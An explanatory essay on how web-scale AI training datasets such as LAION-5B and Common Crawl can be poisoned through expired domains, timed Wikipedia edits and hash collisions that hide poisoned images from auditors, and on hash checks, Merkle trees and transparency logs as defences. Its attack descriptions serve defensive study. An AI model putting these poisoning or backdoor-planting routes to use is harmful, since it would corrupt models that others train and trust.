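# Snapshots and hashes as protection for web-scale training data

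## How web datasets are built and when their contents can change

Snapshots and hashes are two ways to make sure that an AI model trains on the data that was originally collected. Developers build training sets from billions of pieces of text and images on the public web, which keeps changing after the data is collected. A domain name may pass to a new owner, or a vandal may rewrite an encyclopedia article that an editor repairs ten minutes later. A dataset's *provider* is the person or organization that assembles and publishes it, and a *client* is anyone who downloads it to train a model. Whether a change on the web ends up in a model's training data depends on exactly what the provider published and when the client downloaded it.

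### From checked collections to crawled ones

Image datasets used to be small because people looked at every item. Human annotators labelled the pictures in MS-COCO and Visual Genome, two standard research collections. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) give their sizes in *LAION-5B* as 330,000 and about 5 million examples. Then OpenAI trained CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with text, on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. On ImageNet, a standard test of recognising what a picture shows, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy without having trained on the test's own labels, compared with a previous best of 11.5% under the same condition. Other companies used even more pairs, up to 6.6 billion for Google's BASIC, but none of them released their data. LAION, a German non-profit research organisation, built LAION-5B to give everyone else a comparable dataset. It contains 5.85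 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English.

Nobody can look through a collection of that size. Developers have accepted this partly because neural networks cope well with random mistakes, such as wrong captions, whose effects mostly cancel out. Deliberate mistakes are more dangerous because they all push the model the same way, so a small number can teach it something specific. Placing or altering training data to make a model misbehave is called *data poisoning*. One possible result is a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that ordinary testing misses because it appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, give the example of a poisoned intrusion detector that an attacker can reliably get past by hiding the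 trigger in their network traffic. They also judge it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet the public data it relies on.

For years, researchers studying poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already edit the training set, and they studied how much harm would follow and how a defender might notice. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider could get bad data into a web-scale dataset in the first place. They knew of no real attack of this kind at the time. Their paper, which a security conference published in 2024, identified two routes and proposed defences for both. The route open to an attacker depends on the form in which a provider publishes the dataset.

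### Links or copies

A *link-list dataset* lists web addresses with captions or labels, and each client must fetch the contents from those addresses. A *stored snapshot* contains the content itself, as it was when captured. Carlini and colleagues call the first kind "distributed" and the second "centralized".

LAION-5B is a list of links that LAION built from the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that has crawled the web since 2008. LAION searched the code of the archived pages for images with *alt text*, the short description that screen readers read aloud to blind visitors. Roughly 300 small cloud machines then downloaded the images. LAION dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image data, and ran the rest through CLIP, which scores how well an image fits its text. LAION kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 (the maximum is 1) and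 other pairs that scored at least 0.26. This step removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates.

For each surviving pair, Schuhmann and colleagues released a table row containing an identifier, the picture's address, the text, the picture's height and width, the CLIP score, and automatic scores for watermarks and sexual content, but not the picture itself. LAION writes on its website, in *Questions, answered*, that it "subsequently discarded all the photos" and that anyone who wants them must download them again, for which it suggests a tool called img2dataset. LAION (2024) removed known links to suspected child sexual abuse material before releasing the dataset's current version, Re-LAION-5B, which still pairs text with links.

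Common Crawl publishes stored snapshots. About once a month it releases an archive of the pages its crawler received, and the November 2026 archive contains 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes before compression (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes). Wikipedia's "dumps" are stored snapshots too. Through the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page, anyone can fetch a complete copy of the source text of every public wiki the foundation runs. The foundation dropped its mid-month run in January 2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), a ticket in its public task tracker, so older descriptions of a twice-monthly schedule are out of date. The foundation's commercial arm, Wikimedia Enterprise, also offers a snapshot of English and French articles in a form meant for machine learning.

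Copies are plainly more dependable than links, but Carlini and colleagues list storage costs, privacy and copyright as reasons that providers distribute links instead. The images that LAION-5B links to would fill several hundred terabytes, which is a lot for a non-profit to store. Size alone probably does not explain the choice, since Common Crawl distributes copies of pages, and its archive for a single month takes up about 85 tebibytes after compression. The legal reasons seem more important, at least for LAION. It describes its datasets as "simply indexes to the internet", and tells photographers who want their work taken out that there is nothing to remove, because it neither stores nor distributes any images. It does accept requests under European privacy law to delete a row that links to someone's personal image, but it cannot delete the row from past releases that other people share.

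Links also leave some control with whoever runs the original site. If someone removes a photograph from their own web page, later downloads of the dataset won't include it. A stranger who gains control of the page can also replace the photograph with something else, which later downloads will then include.

### One picture from capture to download

Schuhmann and colleagues print a sample entry that pairs a picture with the text "Green Apple Chair". Suppose a furniture shop uploaded the picture to its website and wrote the alt text. Later, Common Crawl's crawler fetches the page and stores its code, which includes the text and the picture's address. Later still, one of LAION's machines requests the picture from that address. This is the picture's *capture time*, the moment when the provider's crawler fetches an item. CLIP scores the picture and text as a match, so LAION adds the row to the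 dataset and deletes its copy of the picture.

LAION publishes the list in 2022. A client who starts training in 2026 runs img2dataset, which requests the picture from the shop's address again. The server may send the same photograph, a smaller version of it, an error message or a different picture, but the caption will still read "Green Apple Chair".

Years can pass between the crawl of a page and the release of a dataset, even before a client downloads anything. LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor from 2021, used pages that Common Crawl had crawled between 2014 and 2021. The oldest captions were therefore about seven years old at release, and a picture could have changed after its page was crawled but before LAION downloaded it. The CLIP filter probably removes many of the pairs in which the new picture no longer matches the caption, but it checks only that match and can't identify who put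 the picture there.

A stored snapshot has a shorter timeline. Common Crawl collected the pages in its August 2026 archive from 7 to 20 August and released the archive on 24 August (*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). A client who downloads it in December gets the August pages, even if the sites have since changed.

An attacker can tamper with a web dataset during two periods. The first is before capture, when the attacker can put bad content in place before the provider's crawler arrives. This affects both link lists and stored snapshots. The second is between capture and download. With a link-list dataset, anyone who controls a listed address can change its content for as long as clients keep downloading. Publishing the links helps an attacker somewhat, because it shows which addresses clients will visit. With a stored snapshot, controlling the original site is no longer useful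 after capture, and an attacker would have to gain access to the provider's storage or the client's copy.

### Split-view and frontrunning poisoning

*Split-view poisoning* means changing the content behind a listed address so that clients receive something different from what the provider saw. The tampering happens at a time *s* between the provider's capture at *t* and the client's download at *t′*, so *t* < *s* < *t′*. Carlini and colleagues concentrate on the simplest way this can happen, which is through expired domains. Domain names are leased, and when the owner stops paying, somebody else can register the name and answer every request sent to the old addresses. The attacker does not need to know when a client will download the data, because control of the name lasts. The attacker cannot change the captions, however, because they are part of the list. Only the list is constant in a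 dataset like LAION-5B, though developers tend to treat the content behind the addresses as constant too.

*Frontrunning poisoning* means altering an editable page shortly before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot keeps the bad version. The attacker has no lasting control over anything. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, but volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. If Δ is the time they need to find and reverse a particular bad edit, an edit made at time *s* gets into a snapshot taken at time *t* when *t* − Δ ≤ *s* ≤ *t*. The attacker therefore needs to know roughly when the capture will happen, which a regular public schedule makes possible. Storing a copy rules out split-view poisoning, but it also preserves the vandalised text after volunteers repair the live article, and every client who downloads the copy gets that text. The move to monthly dumps gives an attacker fewer chances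 in a year, but a bad edit that gets in stays in the newest dump for longer.

Frontrunning is one form of *pre-capture poisoning*, which is any poisoning already in place when the data is captured. An ordinary website has no volunteers to revert malicious changes, so the owner of a page can put up bad content and leave it there until a crawler comes by. *AI Data Security* (2025), official guidance from the US National Security Agency and its American, Australian, New Zealand and British partners, adopts the names "split-view" and "frontrunning". It treats web-crawled data as a separate and greater risk because such data has no trusted curators looking for malicious edits and no original curated version to which a hash could attach. Anyone can compute a hash of a Common Crawl file, but that gives no reason to think the content was clean when the crawler fetched it.

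Carlini and colleagues propose that providers counter frontrunning by visiting pages in random order over a longer period, or by introducing a *hold period*, a delay between capture and release in which moderators can find and reverse bad edits. They propose using hashes to defend against split-view poisoning.

### Two kinds of fingerprint

A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single byte gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches the first file's string. A provider can compute the hash of each picture when it is captured and publish the hash next to the picture's address. In a *hash check*, the client computes the hash of the file it receives and discards the file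 if the two hashes differ.

Hashes suit a provider who cannot keep the images. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so hashes for all of LAION-5B would take up about 190 gigabytes, compared with several hundred terabytes for the images. The provider has to compute the hashes while it still holds the files, because a hash made from a later download identifies only what was at the address on that day.

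However, a cryptographic hash is just as sensitive to a *benign change*, one made with no intent to poison. If the furniture shop saves its photograph again at a slightly different quality, no visitor will see the difference, but the hash no longer matches and the client discards a good picture. A *perceptual hash* is a fingerprint designed to stay nearly the same under small visible changes. Software typically computes it from the coarse pattern of light and dark in the image, and a client accepts a picture whose fingerprint is close enough to the published one. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture so that its perceptual hash still passes. Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would save more good data but would not meaningfully prevent the attack, and they recommend cryptographic hashes despite the loss. The NSA and its partners likewise advise providers to attach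 a cryptographic hash to all the raw data a dataset refers to, and clients to discard whatever fails the check.

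## What a hash check proves and what it assumes

Carlini and colleagues write that hash checks give "perfect protection" against split-view poisoning. This is true as long as three conditions hold, each of which can fail separately: the hash function is sound, the provider hashed the file before anyone tampered with it, and the client has the provider's genuine list.

### The check, step by step

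The provider fetches the photograph of the green chair as a file *x*, computes its hash *h* = H(*x*) with a function H such as SHA-256, and publishes *h* in the same row as the address and caption. A client who later receives a file *x′* from that address keeps it only if H(*x′*) = *h*. The client's software has to hash the file before any resizing or conversion, because the provider computed *h* from the original bytes.

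Publishing hashes instead of pictures saves storage (the 5.5 billion rows of Re-LAION-5B would need about 177 gigabytes of hashes), but the provider cannot restore a lost or altered picture, since a hash identifies the original but cannot reproduce it. Someone who buys a lapsed domain can no longer get clients that check the hashes to accept a poisoned picture, but can still remove the original from every later download by serving anything else. Removing pictures is a much weaker attack than replacing them, though it could matter if one person controlled most of the pictures of some subject.

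Attacks through expired domains prompted the hash check, and they are the only kind Carlini and colleagues measured. The check also catches changes made by hackers, by site owners under pressure, and by anyone tampering with unencrypted traffic on its way to the client, because it detects any change in the bytes that arrive, whatever the cause.

A matching hash shows that the client has the same bytes the provider hashed, but it is not evidence that those bytes were good. If a site's owner posted a poisoned picture before the crawler came, the published hash is the hash of that picture. The check will then reject any replacement, including a clean photograph posted later by an honest new owner.

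### What the provider hashed, and when

A hash covers only the bytes that went into it. If the provider hashes only the picture, someone who can edit the list can attach a false caption to an unchanged picture, and the picture will still pass the check.

A hash of a web page's code doesn't cover images stored in separate files. Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2017) demonstrated this in *Difficulties of Timestamping Archived Web Pages* by setting up a deliberately dishonest archive and storing a NASA page about carbon dioxide in it. They first changed the page's latest reading from 406.31 to 270.31 parts per million. This changed the SHA-256 hash of the page's code, so a reader who had kept the earlier hash would have noticed. They then altered a graph on the page, but the hash stayed the same because the graph was a separate image file. They could detect this change only by hashing every embedded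 file and then hashing the list of those hashes. A dataset provider can similarly hash each row's address, caption and picture hash together.

Timing matters as much as coverage, so a provider has to hash its pictures before deleting them. Aturban, Alam and colleagues (2019) argue in *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* that trust in an archived page starts when somebody computes its hash and publishes it. Ideally, the archive does this immediately after crawling the page. They give the example of Joy-Ann Reid, an American television host who claimed in 2018 that someone had tampered with her old blog, the Internet Archive's copies of it, or both. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its pages. If an independent service had hashed the copies when the archive made them, comparing hashes would have shown whether the copies had changed since. Hashes made in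 2018 could not have shown this, because they would match whatever the archive held by then. No hash of the copies could have shown whether someone had altered the live blog before the archive captured it.

### Two ways to forge a match

There are only 2^256 possible SHA-256 hashes and far more possible files, so many different files must share a hash. The check assumes that nobody can find such files. How hard they are to find depends on how much freedom the attacker has to choose the files.

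In a *second-preimage attack*, the attacker starts from a given file and looks for a different file with the same hash. In a *collision attack*, the attacker chooses both files and needs only to make their hashes match. Collisions are far easier to find, for the same reason that a group of 23 people probably includes two who share a birthday but probably doesn't include anyone born on 1 May. A set of *k* files contains about *k*²/2 pairs, and each pair is another chance of a match. For an *n*-bit hash, finding a second preimage by guessing takes about 2^*n* attempts, but finding a collision takes only about 2^(*n*/2).

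A stranger who registers the shop's domain after the list is published can't influence the published hash, so they need a second preimage. For SHA-256, finding one takes about 2^256 guesses. Controlling every address in Re-LAION-5B would let an attacker aim at any of 5.5 billion hashes, but this would only reduce the work to about 2^224 guesses.

Someone who controls the page at capture can use a collision to hide a poisoned picture from the provider. They could prepare a harmless picture and a poisoned one with the same hash, show the crawler the harmless one, and swap them after the list comes out. The provider's filters and anyone who audits its data would check the harmless picture, while clients would train on the poisoned one. Showing the crawler the poisoned picture from the start would also pass the hash check, but it would expose that picture to the filters and auditors. A dishonest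 provider could use a collision to deceive its own auditors in the same way.

The table compares three common hash functions. The two middle columns give the work needed by plain guessing, without any clever attack.

| Function | Length of hash | Guesses for a second preimage | Guesses for a collision | Known collisions for the full function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 128 bits | 2^128 | 2^64 | Since 2004 |
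| SHA-1 | 160 bits | 2^160 | 2^80 | Since 2017 |
| SHA-256 | 256 bits | 2^256 | 2^128 | None |

A computer that tried a billion billion files every second would need about ten trillion years to make 2^128 attempts.

### Why MD5 and SHA-1 failed and SHA-256 has not

Ronald Rivest designed MD5 in 1991, and researchers demonstrated collisions in 2004, according to *Security and Privacy Management of IoT Using Quantum Computing* (2025). SHA-1 became a US federal standard in 1995. Researchers published a theoretical attack on it in 2005, and in 2017 Google and the Dutch research centre CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash.

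The two files in the 2017 attack had to start with the same data. Leurent and Peyrin (2020), in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, carried out the first practical *chosen-prefix* collision on SHA-1. In this kind of attack, the attacker picks two different beginnings and computes an ending for each so that the two files have the same hash. This is more dangerous because the attacker can choose how the files differ. The computation took two months on 900 graphics processors. *SHA-1 is a Shambles* puts the cost on cheap rented hardware at about $45,000, compared with $11,000 for a collision of the 2017 kind.

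None of these attacks finds second preimages, so a list with only MD5 hashes probably still protects against a stranger who buys an expired domain. It may not protect against someone who already ran a listed site when the data was captured. There is little reason to accept that weakness in a new dataset, since a SHA-256 hash is only 16 bytes longer than an MD5 hash.

SHA-256 mixes each block of data in 64 steps. Cryptographers measure its safety margin by attacking versions with fewer steps. From 2013 until 2026, the best collision attack covered 31 steps. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*, extended this to 37. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, then described a 38-step attack that would take 2^104.3 computations, and brought a 36-step attack within practical reach.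 In November, Porechna, Benisek and colleagues (2026), in *Free State Words, Claws and Lists*, described a 39-step attack requiring about 2^98.7 computations.

Nobody has run the 39-step attack in full, which would take very roughly 40 billion times as much work as Leurent and Peyrin's SHA-1 collision. The longest version of SHA-256 with a known colliding pair has 36 steps, and Porechna and colleagues still consider the full function's security margin substantial. Attacks advanced eight steps within a year after more than a decade without any gain, which is a good reason to keep watching, but they are still 25 steps short of the full function.

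An outsider who tries to replace a file after capture must find a different file with the same hash, and known attacks are even less help with that. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026) addresses the closely related problem of finding any file that has a given hash, and its practical attacks reach only 20 steps of SHA-256. Theoretical attacks on this problem go beyond 40 steps but are far from practical.

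In November 2026, rumours spread on social media that AI companies had secretly broken widely used cryptography. *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that no major AI lab has published such a break, and that the speculation was mostly about RSA encryption and the digital signatures that protect cryptocurrencies. Several prominent cryptographers have formed a group to review such claims. One of them, Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, advises people who run important systems to have a fallback ready.

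A provider of a link-list dataset needs to prepare a fallback at capture, because once it has deleted the pictures it cannot compute new hashes with a better function. A provider that keeps a stored snapshot can rehash everything at any time. A provider of links could publish two hashes per item from the start. Aturban and colleagues do this in their 2019 system with MD5 and SHA-256, reasoning that an attacker would have to defeat both at once. MD5 is already broken, so most of that protection comes from SHA-256. Pairing SHA-256 with SHA-3, a newer standard with a different internal design, would protect better and would add about 177 gigabytes for a dataset the size of Re-LAION-5B.

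### Who vouches for the list

Even a perfect hash function can't protect against an attacker who can change the published hashes. An intruder on the provider's server can replace the hash of the green chair with that of a poisoned picture, which will then pass the check. Aturban and colleagues cite guidelines for digital archives that therefore recommend keeping hashes apart from the content they protect. Hashes stored on the same server as a snapshot will reveal a damaged download, but an intruder who can alter the snapshot can probably alter the hashes too.

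For their defence, Carlini and colleagues assume that the provider gives every client the same list, that no insider or intruder has altered it, and that the download tool fetches each address and compares the hashes. For stored snapshots, they also assume that every client gets the same data. They chose these assumptions because clients already trust providers and download tools in these ways, so hash checks could be adopted quickly without building a new system. They acknowledge that requiring less trust would be better. Several established techniques can help reduce the trust needed, each dealing with a different part of the problem.

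### Merkle trees

A *Merkle tree* condenses a list into a single hash. For a list of four rows, the provider hashes each row to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It then hashes *a* and *b* together, does the same with *c* and *d*, and hashes the two results together. The last hash is the *root* of the tree, and changing a single character in any row changes the root.

To prove that the third row belongs to the list, someone gives the client that row, the hash *d*, and the joint hash of *a* and *b*. The client hashes the row to get *c*, combines it with *d*, combines the result with the joint hash, and checks that the final hash matches the root. The client doesn't need to see any other row.

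Doubling the length of the list adds one hash to the proof. A list of 2^27 rows, or about 134 million, needs a proof of 27 hashes. That proof takes up 864 bytes, while the hashes of all the rows take up 4.3 gigabytes. A proof for one row of Re-LAION-5B would need 33 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

A client who knows the right root can accept rows from any mirror site or file-sharing network without trusting whoever runs it, which is particularly useful for clients who want only part of a dataset. They still have to get the root from a source they trust, but a root is only 32 bytes long, so a provider can print it in a paper or post it in several independent places. The check can also fail if the person who builds the tree can find collisions in the hash function, because they can then prepare two different rows that fit the same root.

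### Signatures

A *digital signature* ties the root to the provider. The provider signs the root with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that web browsers use signatures to confirm that they have reached an authentic website. If a dataset's root has a valid signature, a client no longer needs to trust the server or network that delivered the list, because an intruder who swaps the list cannot sign the replacement. The client must still trust the provider and rely on it to keep the secret key safe.

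Software usually signs a document's hash instead of the document, so any weakness in the hash function also weakens the signature. Leurent and Peyrin demonstrated this with PGP, a system for encrypting and signing messages in which users certify one another's keys. They made two keys for different identities that collided under SHA-1, so a certification of the first key was also valid for the second.

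AI systems have recently found weaknesses in signature schemes too. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, although no production system was affected. *Anthropic's AI quantum findings put future encryption under scrutiny* (Eddy, 2026) reports that in November Claude models found a theoretical quantum attack on the signature standard ML-DSA. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that this attack weakens the underlying mathematics only slightly and poses no risk to today's security.

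For a dataset, a weak signature scheme is easier to recover from than a weak hash function. A provider that still has the genuine root can sign it again with a stronger scheme, even after deleting the pictures.

### Trusted timestamps

A signature does not prove when the provider made the list, because the provider can write any date. A *trusted timestamp* is evidence from a third party that a hash existed by a given date. Some services create one by recording the hash in the Bitcoin blockchain, a public ledger that thousands of computers copy. Changing an old entry would require more computing power than the rest of the network has, which Aturban and colleagues consider possible in theory but unlikely in practice. Their 2017 survey of these services describes how OriginStamp combined all the hashes it received in a day into one, while Chainpoint and OpenTimestamps combined hashes with Merkle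 trees. A provider can therefore timestamp billions of rows by submitting only the root.

Suppose the list that contains the green chair has a timestamp from 2022 and the shop's domain changed hands in 2025. A client can be sure, without having to trust the provider, that the picture's hash was on the list about three years before the new owner took over. The client learns nothing about what happened before 2022, including whether the picture was already poisoned, since a poisoned picture gets the same timestamp as a clean one.

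The timestamp is also not evidence that the shop's website ever served the picture. The services that Aturban and colleagues examined accept a file or a hash from the user but do not retrieve anything from a web address. OriginStamp once offered a service that fetched pages itself, but it hashed only a page's main code and was no longer available by 2017.

A provider could also timestamp two different lists on the same day and give them to different clients. Both timestamps would be valid.

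### Transparency logs

A *transparency log* is a public record that lets clients check that they all see the same entries. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar log for the addresses, captions and hashes in a dataset, so that a compromised provider cannot quietly give one client a different list. They add that the log could help people find wrong captions and expired addresses.

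*Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) explains how such logs work. A server keeps the entries in a Merkle tree, and each client keeps a *checkpoint*, such as the tree's root and the number of entries. The server can prove, in the way described above, that an entry is in the tree. It can also produce a *consistency proof*, which shows that the current tree contains every entry from an earlier version, unchanged, with new entries only at the end. Both kinds of proof stay short as the log grows.

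These proofs do not prevent a dishonest server from keeping two separate logs and showing each to a different group of clients. Each log would be consistent with itself, so no client could detect the deception on its own. Log researchers call this a "split-view attack". It differs from split-view poisoning because the list itself varies from client to client.

Meiklejohn and colleagues solve the problem with *witnesses*, organisations that compare each new checkpoint with the previous one and sign it if the two are consistent. A client accepts a checkpoint only if enough witnesses have signed it. Suppose there are ten witnesses and clients require eight signatures. Two conflicting checkpoints would need sixteen signatures between them, so at least six witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness will not do. Meiklejohn and colleagues prove that their protocol prevents split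 views as long as enough witnesses are honest. In 2020, when they wrote, hardly anyone used a system that let clients compare their views of a log, partly because earlier proposals required large changes to the internet's infrastructure.

With witnesses, a client no longer has to trust the provider to give everyone the same list, but does have to trust that most of the witnesses are not colluding. If the provider gives everyone the same bad list, the log will record it like any other, and someone will have to inspect the list to find the problem. Meiklejohn and colleagues designed a related system, Mog, that lets users efficiently audit their own entries without checking the whole record or relying on a central auditor. Website owners could likewise watch the rows that point to their own pages, though it seems doubtful that many would.

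Dataset providers also have to delete data. LAION, for example, removes some rows on request under European privacy law. This would be impossible if an append-only log contained the rows themselves, so it would be more sensible to log only the root hash of each release. Clients could still confirm that they all had the same version, and the provider could leave the deleted rows out of the next release.

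Hashes give no protection if the client's software never compares them with the hashes of the downloaded data. Carlini and colleagues suggest keeping public logs of the download tools as well, so that nobody can give selected users a modified version. Even a genuine tool protects its users only if the provider put hashes in the list and the users run the tool with the check switched on.

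## What providers publish and what downloaders check

Several large image lists now come with hashes, but the program most people use to download them checks the hashes only if the user turns that option on. Common Crawl and the main public archive of source code hash every item they store, but they also leave the comparison to the client.

In the table, "off by default" means that the client can switch the check on.

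| Dataset | Form | Hash function | What the hash covers | When the provider made it | Does the usual downloader check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig and FaceScrub (photographs of public figures) | Links | Cryptographic | Image file | PubFig's came after release | Two of twelve popular scripts can |
| Conceptual Captions (3.3 million and 12 million captioned images) | Links | SHA-256 | Image file | After release | Off by default |
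| LAION-5B, "joined" version | Links | None for images | Address and caption | Before the image hashes | Nothing to check |
| LAION-5B and Re-LAION-5B | Links | Probably MD5 (sources disagree) | Image file | Early 2023, after release | Off by default |
| COYO-700M (747 million captioned images) | Links | pHash, a perceptual hash | Visible picture | By release in 2022 | Not supported |
| DataComp's CommonPool (12.8 billion captioned images) | Links | SHA-256 | Image file | At the provider's own download | Off by default |
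| MMC4, OBELICS and RefinedWeb (web pages with linked images) | Links for the images | None | – | – | Nothing to check |
| Common Crawl | Stored snapshot | SHA-1 | Page as captured | At capture | Left to the client |
| The Stack v2 (source code) | Identifiers of files in an archive | SHA-1 | Each file | When the archive stored it | Left to the client |
| Any dataset on Hugging Face | Stored files, which may themselves be lists of links | SHA-1 and SHA-256 | Every file in a version | At upload | Only protects clients who name an exact version |

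### Hashes that download scripts ignored

Only two of the link lists that Carlini and colleagues first examined included cryptographic hashes of the images. Both are small collections of faces labelled with names. PubFig, from 2010, links to about 60,000 pictures and had no hashes until version 1.2. FaceScrub, from 2014, links to about 100,000 pictures.

Neither PubFig nor FaceScrub came with an official download program, so other people wrote their own. Carlini and colleagues read the six most popular scripts for each dataset. Ten of the twelve accepted whatever the servers sent without checking the hashes. One FaceScrub script checked them automatically, and one PubFig script could check them if users ran a separate program after the download.

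Twelve scripts for two old datasets are a small sample, but the scripts' developers had access to the hashes and most did not use them. They may not have thought about tampering. They also had some reason to leave the check out, because a script that rejects every changed picture returns a smaller dataset and appears to work less well.

### Conceptual Captions and the 2023 disclosure

Carlini and colleagues wrote to the maintainers of each list they studied and suggested adding a SHA-256 hash for every image. They report that six lists now have them: the two Conceptual Captions sets, LAION-400M, and the three parts of LAION-5B (English, other languages, and captions with no identifiable language). The overview table in their paper still marks all six as lacking hashes, apparently because it describes the lists as they were before the suggestion.

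Conceptual Captions is a favourable case because Carlini and colleagues obtained original images for the smaller of its two sets. Someone had downloaded them in 2018, the year the set came out, so hashes made from those files years later still describe what the provider had at the start. The team also put a backup of the hashes in public Google storage for every list where it had original or nearly original images. A client can compare the two copies of the hashes, which makes it harder for an intruder to change them unnoticed.

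### What LAION hashed

A version of LAION-5B called "joined" had a column of hashes before anyone hashed the dataset's images. Each hash covered only the text of its row, meaning the image's address and caption. For the green chair, the input would be the address of the shop's picture followed by "Green Apple Chair". If a new owner of the domain replaces the picture, the hash stays the same because neither the address nor the caption changes.

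A text hash helps match rows between tables, for example to combine captions with watermark scores, and the name "joined" suggests that this was its purpose. It can also reveal an altered caption. But someone who sees a column of hashes could easily assume, wrongly, that it protects the pictures. In July 2023, a user of LAION's high-resolution subset asked how to check the hash in the metadata, in a discussion post titled *hash in the metadata* (qqlu1992, 2023). The discussion shows no reply. One unanswered question is little evidence about users in general, but it suggests that the documentation was sparse.

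LAION says it computed its image hashes in March 2023 because of Carlini and colleagues' study. It had already published its list of image links in 2022 and discarded the pictures it used to build the list, so the hashes must come from a later download. If someone had bought a furniture shop's domain in 2022 and replaced a picture of a chair before LAION hashed it, the official hash would match the replacement.

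This probably happened rarely, if at all. Carlini and colleagues looked for malicious replacements in the smaller LAION-400M up to August 2022 and found none, although they could inspect only a few thousand domains closely. The late hashes still protect well against anyone who takes over a domain after early 2023.

LAION wrote in 2024 that comparing hashes "allows only matches to previously checked samples" into a training set. That check compared samples with lists of known illegal images and did not look for poison. The statement is also true only for clients that compare the hashes.

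### MD5, SHA-1 or SHA-256?

The sources disagree about which hash function LAION used. Carlini and colleagues say SHA-256. LAION mentions MD5 and SHA-1 when describing how it searched its own records, but only MD5 when explaining how the hashes protect clients. The documentation for *img2dataset* (Beaumont, 2021), the download tool that LAION recommends, gives LAION-5B as an example of a dataset with image hashes, and the command for checking them uses a column named "md5".

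The hashes that clients receive are most likely MD5, because LAION and the tool's author both name it and are closest to the data. LAION probably holds SHA-1 hashes as well, since it matched its records against lists of both kinds. The SHA-256 hashes may be the ones in Google's backup, or Carlini and colleagues may have described what they had recommended instead of what LAION did.

The difference matters for security mainly if an attacker already controlled an address when LAION hashed it, because MD5's known weakness is to collisions. The attacker would have needed considerable foresight to prepare a colliding pair of pictures in time, since LAION had not announced in 2022 that it would hash anything.

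Version 1.47.0 of img2dataset, the usual tool, can compute MD5, SHA-256 and SHA-512 hashes but not SHA-1, so a client that received only LAION's SHA-1 hashes could not check them with it. LAION could settle the question with a line of documentation, but in May 2026 the page for its English Re-LAION list on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, had no description. Hugging Face counted 1,781 downloads of the list in the preceding month.

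### COYO, DataComp and newer lists

COYO-700M, which the South Korean company Kakao Brain released in August 2022, includes a perceptual hash for each picture, computed with the open-source program pHash. As the first section explained, attackers can fool perceptual hashes. Even a client who wants only to catch accidental changes needs extra software, because img2dataset does not compare perceptual hashes. The client must also decide how different two hashes may be before rejecting a picture.

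DataComp, a research project on choosing good training data, published its CommonPool collection in 2023 with a SHA-256 hash in each row, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. It computed the hashes from its own download of the images. CommonPool has more than twice as many rows as LAION-5B, so size is no obstacle to hashing. Hashing also adds very little work for a provider that has already fetched the files to filter them.

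Other providers did not follow. MMC4, RefinedWeb and OBELICS all came out in 2023, after Carlini and colleagues first released their paper. Each links to between 276 million and 375 million images, and Carlini and colleagues found no cryptographic hashes in any of them when they revised the paper. Unlike LAION's datasets, these contain whole web pages, with pictures between passages of text. They include the text itself but only link to the pictures, so a new owner of a domain can replace a picture while the text around it stays as it was collected.

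A provider can avoid the problem by distributing the pictures themselves. Carlini and colleagues give the example of YFCC100M, a collection of photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr. The photographers had released their work under Creative Commons licences, which permit copying, so distributing it did not raise the same legal difficulty that LAION faces. Few pictures on the wider web carry such a licence.

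### The check in img2dataset

The settings of img2dataset matter more than those of any other download tool. When Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains and counted the requests to them, about three quarters came from software that identified itself as img2dataset does. The researchers themselves added the tool's option to check SHA-256 hashes.

By default, the tool does not check downloaded pictures against the provider's hashes. Its `compute_hash` setting, which defaults to SHA-256, calculates a hash of every file that arrives and saves it with the caption. A separate setting, `verify_hash`, compares that hash with one from the provider's list and drops the picture if they differ, but its default value is "None".

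One reason the tool does not check hashes by default is that it accepts any list of addresses, and many lists have no hashes. Even when a list has them, the user has to tell the tool which column holds them and which hash function the provider used. Beaumont also presents the check as something for users who want to be "extra safe", and warns that some of the pictures it drops "are actually still good". Speed cannot be the reason, because the tool calculates the hash anyway, and that is most of the computation the check requires.

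The tool does apply a different check by default. Websites can send a marker with an image to say that they do not want AI developers to use it, and img2dataset skips those images unless the user overrides the setting. Its developers were evidently willing to lose some data to respect website owners' wishes.

The hashes that the tool saves are still useful because they record what the client received. Two clients can use them to compare their copies, and a client who later learns of a poisoned picture can search for its hash. A client can also compare the saved hashes with a provider's SHA-256 list long after the download.

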